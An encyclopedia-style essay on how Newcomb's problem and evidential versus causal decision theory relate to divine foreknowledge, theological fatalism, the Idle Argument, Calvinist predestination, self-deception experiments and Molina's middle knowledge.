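# Divine foreknowledge and decision theory: choosing when a superhuman predictor has forecast your choice

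## What do divine foreknowledge and Newcomb's problem have in common?

Judaism, Christianity and Islam traditionally teach that God knows everything that will happen, including what people will choose. This knowledge is called divine foreknowledge. These religions also hold people morally responsible for at least some of what they do, which seems to require that some human acts are free. Plantinga (1986), in *On Ockham's Way Out*, traces the debate over whether both teachings can be true back to at least the fifth century.

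Newcomb's problem is much younger and belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. In the problem, a being with an excellent record of forecasting people's choices has either filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects someone to take.

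In both puzzles, an agent has to choose after a predictor has formed a belief about the choice. A predictor here is any being or system, whether divine, human or artificial, that forecasts an agent's choice in advance. Theologians mostly wanted to know whether such an agent is free, while decision theorists mostly wanted to know what the agent should do.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick restated the problem for a general readership in remarks that Martin Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), his column in Scientific American. There are two boxes. One holds $1,000, which in the usual telling the agent can see. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box. It left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing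 or expected the agent to decide randomly, such as by tossing a coin. The agent knows all of this. The predictor makes its forecast, then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and then the agent chooses.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the million is either already in the opaque box or not. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case, so it "dominates" one-boxing. Nozick strengthened the point by imagining a friend who has been looking into the opaque box through a transparent back. Whatever the friend sees, they will hope the agent takes both boxes.

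The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. People who took both boxes have almost always left with $1,000, and people who took only one have almost always left with $1 million. A bystander could sensibly bet, giving high odds, that the next person to take both boxes will get only $1,000, and Nozick added that this person could sensibly make the same bet.

How good does the predictor have to be for this second argument to work? Let p be the probability that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected value of an act is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

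- One box: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- Two boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

The two are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, that is, at p = 0.5005. Above that figure one-boxing has the higher expected value. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, works the case of p = 0.9, where one-boxing comes to $900,000 and two-boxing to $101,000. The predictor therefore need not be anything like a god. At p = 0.5, where the forecast is no better than a coin toss, two-boxing leads by exactly the $1,000 in the first box, and a slight improvement in accuracy is enough to wipe out that lead. (The figure of 0.5005 assumes that each extra dollar matters as much as the one before. As Nozick noted, the cutoff moves if it does not.)

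The p in these sums is the chance that the predictor forecast an act, given that the agent performs it. The philosopher Isaac Levi stressed that this is different from the share of the predictor's forecasts that came true. Suppose a predictor forecast two-boxing for 990 players out of 1,000 and one-boxing for the other ten, and nine in ten forecasts of each kind were right. Then 108 players took one box, and only nine of them got the million. Craig answers that Nozick's description excludes such cases, because Nozick stipulates that all earlier one-boxers got the million and that the clever two-boxers ended up with $1,000.

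### Good effects and good news

Two general rules of choice underlie the two arguments. One, evidential decision theory, is to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Richard Jeffrey had made this rule precise before Nozick wrote. He weighted each payoff by the agent's degree of belief in getting it conditional on performing the act, according to *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of a book by the philosopher Ellery Eells. The sums with p above use this method and favor one-boxing.

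Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Taking a box doesn't change what somebody put in it yesterday, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability, q, that the million is there for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, which is the dominance argument in terms of expected value.

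Nozick used an example to show why someone might judge a choice by its effects rather than by what it is evidence of. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines people toward scholarship. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball. In Craig's version of the payoffs, school is worth −20 with the gene and 100 without it, and baseball is worth −25 and 95, so school is better by five either way. But suppose that nine in ten of those who choose school have the gene, and only one in ten of those who choose baseball do. Weighted by those probabilities, school has an expected value of −8 and baseball 83. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice cannot change who the father was.

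The example is strong evidence that a correlation between act and outcome is not always a reason to act, but it is weaker evidence about which boxes to take. Nozick warned that merely producing a similar easy case does not settle a hard one, because whatever makes the easy case easy may also be a reason to decide it differently. The gene does not respond to the man's reasoning about baseball, but the predictor has presumably forecast the agent's reasoning about the boxes.

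### The argument for theological fatalism

Theological fatalism is the thesis that infallible foreknowledge of an act makes the act unavoidable and so unfree. The simplest argument for it contains a mistake, which Thomas Aquinas identified in the thirteenth century. If God knows that Jones will mow his lawn, the argument goes, then Jones must mow it, and what must happen is not up to Jones. Plantinga, following Aquinas, separates two readings of the first claim:

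- Necessarily, if God knows that Jones will mow, Jones will mow.
- If God knows that Jones will mow, then Jones's mowing is itself necessary.

The first reading is true and harmless. Anyone who sees Socrates sitting can be sure that he is sitting, but it does not follow that he was unable to stand. The argument needs the second reading, and there seems to be no reason to believe it.

A better argument gets the missing necessity from time. Jonathan Edwards gave a clear version in the eighteenth century, and a 1965 paper by the philosopher Nelson Pike began the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) sets out a ten-step form of it. Slightly condensed, and with Pike's example of Jones and his lawn, it runs:

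1. Eighty years ago God infallibly believed that Jones would mow his lawn this Saturday.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what has already happened (the fixity of the past).
3. So nobody can now do anything about God's having held that belief.
4. Necessarily, if God held that belief, Jones mows (the meaning of "infallibly").
5. If nobody can do anything about one fact, and a second fact necessarily follows from it, then nobody can do anything about the second fact either (the transfer of necessity).
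6. So nobody, Jones included, can now do anything about his mowing. He cannot do otherwise.
7. Someone who cannot do otherwise does not act freely.
8. So Jones does not mow freely.

Pike himself reached step 6 differently. If Jones could refrain from mowing, he would have the power to do something that would have made God's belief false, or would have made it the case that God never held that belief, or that God did not exist. Pike thought all three were impossible. Plantinga agrees that the first and third are impossible but disputes the second.

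No step in the argument mentions a cause. Todd stresses this in *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, in reply to the common objection that God's beliefs do not make people do things. The argument does not require that they do, and Pike was willing to suppose that Jones's mowing had no cause at all.

Philosophers broadly agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep both infallible foreknowledge and freedom has to reject a premise. Few have disputed step 5. The best-known replies fall elsewhere:

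- Boethius, in the sixth century, rejected step 1 because he thought God is outside time and so did not believe anything eighty years ago.
- William of Ockham, in the fourteenth, rejected step 2 as a claim about the whole past and exempted God's beliefs about the future.
- Augustine, on one reading, rejected step 7, since God's foreknowledge does not force anyone to act.
- Open theists, a modern school, reject step 1 by denying that God has infallible foreknowledge, and so keep human freedom.

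Step 4 holds only if "infallibly" means that the predictor could not possibly err. A predictor that never in fact errs is merely inerrant. Someone who knows on good evidence when the university term begins has foreknowledge in the ordinary sense and may never have been wrong about such dates, but events could still have proved the belief false. Writers on decision theory often use "infallible" more loosely. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, for instance, defines an infallible predictor as one that is certainly actually correct. This amounts to inerrancy that the agent is sure of, which does not support step 4.

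The two-boxer and the fatalist both argue from the premise that the past is fixed. The two-boxer reasons that the choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so the extra $1,000 is free money. The fatalist reasons that the forecast is fixed and the choice cannot depart from it, so the choice is fixed too. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, the two-boxer's argument still applies, but the fatalist's does not, because the choice can depart from the forecast. If the predictor is infallible, the two arguments conflict. The $0 and $1,001,000 entries in the table become impossible, and if the fatalist is right, the agent has only one possible act and no alternative to compare it with.

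### Early reactions: the predictor as God

Nozick first suggested that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains before making a forecast. He then added in parentheses that it could also be God, and many readers imagined it that way. Newcomb seems to have thought of the predictor in a similar way. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that he would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. Gregory Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him.

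Philosophers who connected Newcomb's problem with foreknowledge drew different conclusions about freedom, several of which Craig collects. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit held that a being with such a record would be evidence that free choice between the boxes is an illusion, but that people have to behave as if the choice were free. Don Locke argued that once an infallible predictor has made its forecast, the agent can no more choose differently than the predictor can change its past forecast. George Schlesinger reasoned in the opposite direction and concluded that an infallible, omniscient predictor cannot exist.

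In a letter to Scientific American, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov described himself as a determinist and said he would take both boxes without hesitation. If God had foreseen this and left the box empty, Asimov would at least have cast "a vote, however futile, for free will." If the million was there, he would have the money and proof that God can be wrong. Nozick observed that nobody wrote in with the corresponding argument for taking one box, though it seems just as good. A one-boxer either gets a million dollars or shows that the predictor is fallible.

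Most of the other correspondents were less defiant. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four argued that the predictor could not exist. The letters came from readers who cared enough to write, so they are weak evidence about people in general.

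Ahern (1979), in *Foreknowledge*, explicitly connected Pike's argument with Newcomb's problem and thought the issue might never be settled. As Craig reports Ahern's reasoning, one must accept either that people control God's past beliefs without any backward causation, or that an otherwise free act stops being free merely because someone foreknew it, and both are hard to believe. Craig objects that a genuine contradiction of this kind would be a reason to give up divine foreknowledge rather than accept a paradox. He thinks there is no contradiction, because God's foreknowing a choice implies that the agent will not choose otherwise, but not that the agent could not.

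### Freedom, dependence and rational choice

These writers were often answering different questions. One is whether the agent is free. Another is whether the past depends on the choice, so that the predictor would have believed something else if the agent had been going to choose differently. A third is what it is rational to do. Answering one of these questions does not by itself answer the others.

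Ockham's modern followers tend to say that Jones is free because God's belief depends on what Jones will do. Augustine's followers can accept that the past is entirely fixed and that Jones has no alternative, and still call him free because God's foreknowledge doesn't help explain why he mows. Both camps agree that Jones is free, but they disagree about whether anyone can do anything about the past.

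Whether people have free will is also a separate question from which choice is rational. Asimov believed in determinism but was firm that he would take both boxes. He would do so for what the act expressed, and he expected it to cost him a million dollars. Some of Gardner's readers thought that a predictable decision could not be a real choice, and that the problem therefore contradicted itself. Nozick found this hard to defend, since the predictor forecasts choices, and he pointed out that a decision could be predictable without having been caused.

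Whether the forecast depends on the act bears more closely on what to do than whether the agent is free. Nozick, who otherwise defended taking both boxes, thought it was clear that one should take only the opaque box if the predictor somehow sees the future choice. His reason concerned how the forecast is related to the act, not whether the agent is free. The conflict over the boxes also arises when the predictor doesn't threaten anyone's freedom. At p = 0.9, the predictor is wrong one time in ten, so step 4 of the fatalist argument is false of it, but the agent still has to decide between an expected $900,000 and a certain extra $1,000.

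## If my choice is already known, why deliberate or make an effort?

An ancient argument concludes that if the outcome is already settled, there is no point in doing anything about it. Greek philosophers called it the Idle Argument, because anyone who followed it would live a life of complete inaction. Cicero states it in *On Fate* (44 BC), which The Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. His example is a sick person who wonders whether to call a doctor:

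1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument does not need fate. The reasoning is the same if we replace "you are fated to recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover". The argument therefore also applies to a predictor that knows the outcome but does nothing to bring it about.

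The Idle Argument concludes that it is pointless for Jones to mow his lawn because the grass will end up the same length either way. A person could find that absurd and still accept the conclusion of theological fatalism, which is that Jones does not mow freely. Even so, *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) notes that the Idle Argument still occupies able philosophers.

### Events that are fated together

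The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who lived in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate. He could not reject step 3, so he rejected the two before it. Some events, he said, are fated on their own. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Other events are fated together with the things that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent. In the same way, the patient's call to the doctor is fated along with the recovery.

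In *Against Celsus*, written in the third century AD, the Christian theologian Origen made the same point with a parody. If you are fated to have children, you will have them whether or not you have sex, and if you are fated not to have them, sex will not help. So there is no point in having sex. Nobody believes this conclusion, and the argument about the doctor has the same form.

Celsus, a pagan critic, had argued that Jesus made Judas a traitor by predicting the betrayal. Origen replied that the betrayal would have happened without the prediction, and that Jesus could predict it because it was going to happen. Celsus had also said that what a god predicts must "by all means" come to pass. Origen agreed if this meant that the event will happen, but not if it meant that the event could not have failed to happen. Aquinas drew much the same distinction a thousand years later.

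Chrysippus's reply gives the patient a reason to call the doctor, but it does not show that calling is up to the patient. The skeptic Carneades thought this was the real difficulty. According to Cicero, he replaced the Idle Argument with another: if everything has antecedent causes, everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. He concluded that, since something is in our power, not everything happens by fate. Someone who shares Carneades's worry about freedom can still agree with Chrysippus that fate is no excuse for not calling the doctor.

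### The mistake in terms of probability

Suppose that 90% of patients who call a doctor recover, compared with 40% of those who do not. If half of all patients call, 65% recover overall. Someone who follows the Idle Argument uses a single probability of recovery, such as this 65%, whether or not they call, and so concludes that calling would cost money without improving their chances.

But the 65% is only an average of the other two figures. Every patient will either recover or not, but that does not mean the chance of recovery is the same whatever the patient does. A patient deciding whether to call the doctor should compare the 90% chance of recovery after calling with the 40% chance otherwise. Calling raises the chance by 50 percentage points, so it is worthwhile whenever half the value of recovering is more than the fee.

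This is also why the reply works equally well against the argument from foreknowledge. A predictor that knows the patient will recover presumably also knows whether the patient will call a doctor. The patient knows neither and has to rely on the two percentages.

### Does the two-boxer make the same mistake?

The dominance argument for taking both boxes looks uncomfortably similar to the argument for not seeing a doctor. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, and staying at home saves the doctor's fee whether or not the patient recovers. In both problems, the outcome is strongly correlated with the act. The philosopher Tad Brennan has used Newcomb's problem to clarify a dispute between the Stoics and their critics.

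A dominance argument also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) shows. The usual table for Newcomb's problem has one column for each forecast. Another table, just as accurate, has one column for a correct forecast and one for a mistaken forecast:

| | Forecast is correct | Forecast is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
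| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act is better in both columns, so dominance gives no advice. A two-boxer needs a reason for preferring the first table.

The two-boxer's reason is causal. The Idle Argument fails because calling a doctor helps cause recovery, so the patient's act influences which column of the table is the real one. Taking one box, by contrast, does not put money in it. On this view, dominance reasoning is safe when the act has no influence over which column is real. The contents of the box meet that condition. The columns in the second table do not, because once the predictor has made its forecast, the agent's choice settles whether the forecast is correct.

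If causal influence is what matters, this reply answers Chrysippus's charge against the two-boxer. An evidential decision theorist will say that the columns must be probabilistically independent of the act, and by that standard the two arguments fail for the same reason. The comparison with the Idle Argument therefore cannot settle the dispute. Even some two-boxers doubt the usual argument. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the causal version of the dominance principle is false. They still recommend taking both boxes, but on the basis of a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

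### "Shall we not give up deeds?"

A well-known hadith, a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words, contains a similar exchange about the divine decree. The ninth-century collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim both include it. At a funeral in Medina, Muhammad told his companions that God had already written down everyone's place in paradise or hell. One of them asked whether they should rely on what was written and give up deeds. He told them to act, because each person would find it easy to do the deeds that fit the end for which God had created them.

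As with Chrysippus, the decree includes the deeds as well as the outcome, so it gives nobody a reason to stop acting. But this answer allows two views of how deeds relate to paradise. They might be the means of getting there, like the doctor's treatment. Or they might be a sign that God has already chosen the person for paradise, which would make the believer's situation more like Newcomb's problem.

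### Working for a sign of salvation

Calvinism takes the second view. According to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination, God has chosen some people (the elect) for salvation and left the rest to damnation, and nothing anyone does can change this. Good works do not earn salvation, but they are a sign of it because the elect tend to do them.

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, the sociologist Max Weber argued that this doctrine made believers work harder, even though it might seem to invite idleness. Believers desperately wanted to know whether they were among the elect, and their pastors recommended hard, disciplined work as the best way to become confident of it. Such work could relieve their fear of damnation even though it could not earn them salvation. Weber thought that the resulting habit of working hard and saving the proceeds helped capitalism develop.

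Bertram (2012), in *Max Weber’s Newcomb problem*, sets out the believer's choice as a decision problem:

| | Already among the elect | Already damned |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard and saves | Heaven after a life of self-denial | Hell after a life of self-denial |
| Enjoys life | Heaven after a life of pleasure | Hell after a life of pleasure |

Enjoying life is better whether one is saved or damned, but it is also evidence of damnation. Weber's Calvinist gives up the pleasure for the same reason that the one-boxer gives up the $1,000. Bertram found that the Lithuanian scholar Zenonas Norkus had already published the comparison. A reader added that Michael Resnik's textbook *Choices* (1987) used the Calvinist as a standard example.

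Newcomb's predictor fills the box because it expects the agent to take only that box. For Calvin, God's choice of a person is the cause of both that person's good works and their salvation, rather than a response to works he foresees. God can foresee the works because he has predestined them, though a predictor might know a choice in other ways. Because the works and the reward have a common cause, the believer is closer to the son in Nozick's example, whose father may have carried a fatal gene, than to someone facing the two boxes. The match with Newcomb's problem would be much better if God chose people for the faith or conduct he foresaw in them, as Calvin's Arminian opponents held.

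Under causal decision theory, it is irrational to work for the sign unless the work does some good in this life, such as calming the believer's fears. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (1994) disagrees. In *Temps et rationalité*, he groups Weber's Calvinist with other common-cause versions of Newcomb's problem. He grants that someone who makes the evidential choice seems to claim a power over the past and to observe herself from the outside, but he defends the choice as rational. He later developed a related idea into an equilibrium concept for games.

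According to the Stanford University News Service, Dupuy described two irreducible forms of rationality at a colloquium in the early 1990s. In one, people act to cause future benefits, as when they quit smoking to protect their health. In the other, they act to provide evidence that they are already saved. He thought the second could be just as valid, especially when people cannot know the causes of what will happen to them.

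That last condition weakens the case for Weber's Calvinist. If someone doesn't know why two things go together, one may well cause the other, and even a causal decision theorist might act on the correlation. But the Calvinist is not ignorant in this way, because his doctrine says that works contribute nothing to salvation.

### King Solomon and the smoking gene

Philosophers have devised more ordinary examples with the same structure. The best known is based on the statistician Ronald Fisher's suggestion in the 1950s that smoking might not cause lung cancer. Instead, a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but suppose Fisher had been right. Quitting would be some evidence that a smoker lacked the gene, but it would not change the smoker's genes or prevent cancer. Most people conclude that someone who enjoys smoking would then have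 no medical reason to stop.

The example of King Solomon comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), a founding paper of causal decision theory. Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He has learned that some kings have charisma and others do not, and that a king cannot change this as an adult. Kings without charisma tend to act unjustly, and their subjects often overthrow them. The subjects rebel because of these kings' sneaky and undignified bearing, not because of the injustice. Solomon knows that sending for the woman would be unjust, but he does not know whether he has charisma.

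If Solomon sends for her, he gets evidence that he lacks charisma and that a revolt is likely. Evidential decision theory seems to tell him to refrain for that reason. Gibbard and Harper argue that a rational person considers what would happen if he performed each act. Solomon would be no more likely to face a revolt if he sent for her than if he did not, so the danger of revolt is no reason to refrain. (There are moral reasons, of course, but the example sets them aside.)

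### The tickle defense

Defenders of evidential decision theory have a reply that applies to both examples. The smoking gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. A person deciding whether to smoke can usually feel this desire, the "tickle" that gives the defense its name. The desire is already evidence about the gene, so smoking may add no more.

Suppose 1,000 people divide up as follows:

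| | Have the gene | Do not have the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the craving and smoke | 360 | 90 |
| Feel the craving and abstain | 40 | 10 |
| Feel no craving and smoke | 10 | 40 |
| Feel no craving and abstain | 90 | 360 |

Of the 500 smokers, 370 (74%) have the gene, compared with only 26% of the abstainers, so smoking looks like strong evidence of having the gene. But among people who feel the craving, the gene is equally common in those who smoke (360 of 450, or 80%) and those who abstain (40 of 50, also 80%). People who know that they have the craving therefore learn nothing more about their genes from whether they smoke. They may then smoke under evidential decision theory, as they may under causal decision theory.

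Solomon can reason in the same way. If a lack of charisma leads kings to act unjustly by giving them unjust desires, he already has evidence that he lacks charisma when he notices that he wants to send for the woman, and restraining himself will not change that evidence.

Ellery Eells developed a version of this defense and applied it to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she already knows them, her choice may give her no new evidence about what is in the box. An evidential decision theorist would then take both boxes. But a good enough predictor might also forecast how the agent will respond to those beliefs and desires, including any last-minute change of mind. Her choice would then still be evidence about whether the box holds the million, however well she knew her inclinations beforehand.

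The Calvinist case raises the same difficulty. If election affects only a believer's temptations, then once she has noticed them, resisting them gives her no further evidence that she is elect. But if grace shapes the whole decision, including whether this argument persuades her, her decision may still be evidence of election even after she has taken her earlier feelings into account.

David Lewis raised a different objection to the tickle defense in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He accepted that it works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge. But he argued that many people do not know their own motives, and a theory of rational choice should be able to advise them too.

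### The cold-water experiment

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested how well 38 undergraduates knew why they acted when an act was only a sign of something they wanted. Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, typically 30 to 40 seconds. They then exercised and heard a short lecture about two types of heart. One type supposedly went with poor health and an early death, and the other with good health and a long life.

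The lecture was made up and came in two versions. Some students heard that people with the healthy heart type could tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and the others heard the opposite. All of them then put their arms back in the water. On average, the first group lasted almost 12 seconds longer than before, and the second group gave up almost 8 seconds sooner. Both groups moved toward the result they thought was a sign of health, even though keeping an arm in cold water can't change a person's heart type.

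Afterward the researchers asked the students whether they had deliberately changed how long they kept their arms in. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), 29 of the 38 denied it and nine admitted it. About 60% of those who denied it believed they had the healthy type of heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it. That 20% is only about two of the nine students, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

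It does make sense, however, because the test is informative only if people keep their arms in for as long as they naturally can. Students who knew they had been trying to get a good result had reason to distrust it. Tversky told the Stanford University News Service that denying the attempt to oneself was "an essential step" toward concluding that one was healthy. A Calvinist who does good works only to look like one of the elect has the same problem. If the elect do good works out of faith, his works may not be a sign of election.

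Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying were deceiving themselves, in the sense that they also unconsciously believed they had tried. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that most of the denials were sincere but doesn't think the hidden belief is needed to explain the students' behavior. He thinks it can be explained by their desire for evidence of a healthy heart and their belief that a change in their tolerance would provide it. Mele compares them with a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but never suspects that this is why.

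In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman (2010) found a limit to the effect. In four experiments, participants tracked dots on a screen after hearing that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise figures.

These results are a problem for the tickle defense as a description of real people. The defense works only if agents know their own motives, and most of the students apparently did not, even unconsciously, according to Mele. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether one-boxing is rational. The students were wrong to treat a forced result as good evidence about their hearts. Someone who takes one box to get the million need not hide that motive, because previous players with the same motive also found the money there.

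A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to Newcomb's problem. It gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under one theory, students could imagine that their voting would induce like-minded people to vote too. More of the students given this theory said they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both. Here a student's decision might really be evidence about how similar people would decide, since they would be weighing the same reasons. Causal and evidential decision theorists again disagree about whether that is a reason to vote.

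### Deliberating about a choice one is sure of

So far the agent has not known what she will choose. If she did know, Richard Taylor argued in *Deliberation and Foreknowledge* (1964), she couldn't deliberate about it. To deliberate is to try to make up one's mind, and hers would already be made up, so she could only go through the motions of deliberating.

Taylor's argument concerns what the agent herself knows, so she can still deliberate if someone else, such as God or Newcomb's predictor, knows what she will do. But the argument does raise a problem about God's own choices. *Foreknowledge and Freedom, Theological Problem of* discusses how God can approach the future as an active agent if he already foresees all his own decisions. Some philosophers have suggested that God holds his beliefs about the future only as dispositions, without having them actively in mind. According to the same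 article, such proposals seem to leave God unable to use his foreknowledge to guide his actions.

One can resist Taylor's conclusion by separating two functions of deliberation, settling what to do and working out which reasons are best. Someone who has voted for the same party for 40 years may be sure she will do so again and still read every party's program with care. Taylor could answer that she either isn't quite certain or is only reviewing a decision already made. But her vote may still depend on her thinking, in that a good enough argument would have changed it. If so, her thinking isn't pointless just because she is certain of the outcome, as the doctor's work isn't pointless just because the patient is fated to recover.

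Isaac Levi defended a stronger claim than Taylor's. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so people should not assign any probability to their own options while they are deliberating. One of his arguments starts from the idea that the odds at which a person would bet on an event show how likely she thinks it is. But if someone offers her a bet on what she will do, she can take the bet and then do whatever wins it. Whether she accepts depends on how much she would win and how much she minds doing the act, so her decision doesn't show how likely she thought the act was.

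Levi also argued that self-prediction would make the theory of choice useless. If an agent is certain that she will choose rationally and knows which option is best, she is certain that she will not choose any of the others. The others are then no longer real possibilities for her, so the advice to choose the best option rules nothing out.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), and Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), both reject Levi's thesis. The betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure someone's confidence about her own acts, but she can still have that confidence. People also seem to make these predictions constantly. While still reading the menu, someone can think it 90% likely that she will order the fish, and it would be odd if she had to lose this opinion whenever she began to compare the dishes.

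The critics seem to be right about ordinary confidence, but complete certainty causes a technical problem for evidential decision theory. The theory uses the probability that the million is there given that the agent takes one box. The standard formula divides the probability that the million is there and she takes one box by the probability that she takes one box. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. If she leaves even one chance in a thousand that she will take one box, she can still compare the options.

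## Does it matter how the predictor knows?

Descriptions of Newcomb's problem usually give the predictor's record but say little about its method. Theologians had to think harder about method, because if Jones is still free not to mow his lawn, it is hard to see how God could have known yesterday that he would, rather than just guessed correctly. One reply is that an omniscient being has such knowledge innately, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says skeptics may see this as closer to a non-response.

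Other accounts specify how God knows what a person will do. God might see the act itself, have decreed it, infer it from the present state of the world, or know what each person would do in each situation. These accounts link the act to the forecast differently, and causal decision theory can recommend different choices depending on the link.

### Seeing the choice

Boethius's God is outside time and sees all of history at once. Aquinas compared this to the center of a circle, which is equally present to every point on the circumference. Strictly speaking, such a God does not forecast anything, because he does not exist at a time before the act. A God within time would need what philosophers call a "time telescope" to see events that have not happened yet. This would probably involve backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one.

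On either version, God's knowledge depends on the act, and the contents of the box depend on God's knowledge. The million is in the opaque box because God saw the agent take only that box. This kind of foresight requires only simple foreknowledge, which is knowledge of what will happen, without knowledge of what would happen in other circumstances.

In this case, Nozick saw no puzzle and would take only the opaque box. In a passage Craig quotes, Nozick reasons that such a predictor is no more likely to be wrong than a bystander watching the agent choose. Evidential decision theory also recommends one-boxing, because the choice is excellent evidence about the box's contents. Causal decision theory does too, provided that the act influences what the predictor saw. The philosopher Huw Price told the New Statesman (2025) that everyone accepts one-boxing on that condition.

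People disagree about when the condition holds. Price thinks it holds in Newcomb's problem generally, because he regards causes as means to ends. On his view, one-boxing is a means to having the million in the box, so it counts as a cause of the million being there. But two-boxers deny that one-boxing gets anyone the million, so this definition is unlikely to persuade them.

Craig argues that God's belief depends on the choice without backward causation. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had objected that one-boxing makes sense only if a causal chain runs back from the choice to the prediction and then forward to the box. Craig replies that the choice does not cause the prediction. On his view, Jones's mowing makes the sentence "Jones will mow" true, and God knows it because he knows every truth.

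This may explain how a belief could depend on a later act, but the million is physical money that was already in the box. Peter van Inwagen raised a similar difficulty for Boethius. A timeless God could create a stone slab inscribed with what someone will do at a particular time years later, and the slab would exist in time even if God did not. Newcomb's box is much like the slab, so a one-boxer who appeals to God's vision has to accept that an ordinary physical fact about the past can depend on a present choice.

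### Decreeing the choice

A God who has decided what everyone will do can know their choices by knowing his own plans. Theists who hold this view usually infer it from God's power over creation, not from his foreknowledge.

Here God's decree causes the choice and is also the basis of the forecast. The choice does not affect what is in the box, just as a Calvinist's good works do not affect his salvation. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one, unless the agent already knows what God has decreed.

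### Inferring the choice from present tendencies

The philosopher Peter Geach held that the future can change, because what is "going to" happen depends on where things are now heading. A runaway tram, for example, is going to hit a wall until someone pulls the brake. A God who knew everything about the present would know where everything was heading, and his beliefs would change whenever that did.

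Such beliefs could count as knowledge, but they would not be infallible. In response to this problem, John Martin Fischer suggests that God could start from the kind of evidence that gives people ordinary knowledge of the future, and become certain by reflecting that he is never wrong. David Hunt objects that this is circular, and that most future events are too far off for anyone to have such evidence about them yet.

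Geach's God would be a well-informed but fallible predictor. The agent's earlier character and circumstances lead to both the forecast and, in most cases, the choice. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only one if the predictor is accurate enough and the agent does not already know which way she is leaning.

### Knowing what each person would do

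Luis de Molina, a Spanish Jesuit of the sixteenth century, gave the most elaborate account. He divided God's knowledge into stages, which are stages of explanation and not of time:

1. God knows all necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic.
2. God knows what every possible free agent would do in every possible circumstance.
3. God decides which agents and circumstances to create.
4. God combines the second and third stages, and so knows everything that will happen.

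The second stage is middle knowledge. Molina called it "middle" because it comes between God's knowledge of necessary truths and his knowledge of his own creative will. It is knowledge of conditionals such as "if Jones were offered the two boxes on Saturday, he would freely take one." These are contingent, meaning they could have been false, but God does not decide which are true. He can use them to decide what to create, and a bargainer who knew them could use them to steer people.

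With middle knowledge, the forecast depends on the conditional about what Jones would do. Evidential decision theory recommends one box, but what causal decision theory recommends is less clear. If the conditional is true because of what Jones chooses, the forecast depends on his choice and he should take one box. The philosopher Robert Adams argued in 1991 that Molina's followers cannot say the conditional is true for that reason. On their view, it is already true when God decides whether to create Jones, and its truth rules out his doing anything else in those circumstances. If so, the conditional explains both the forecast and the act, and a causal decision theorist would take both boxes.

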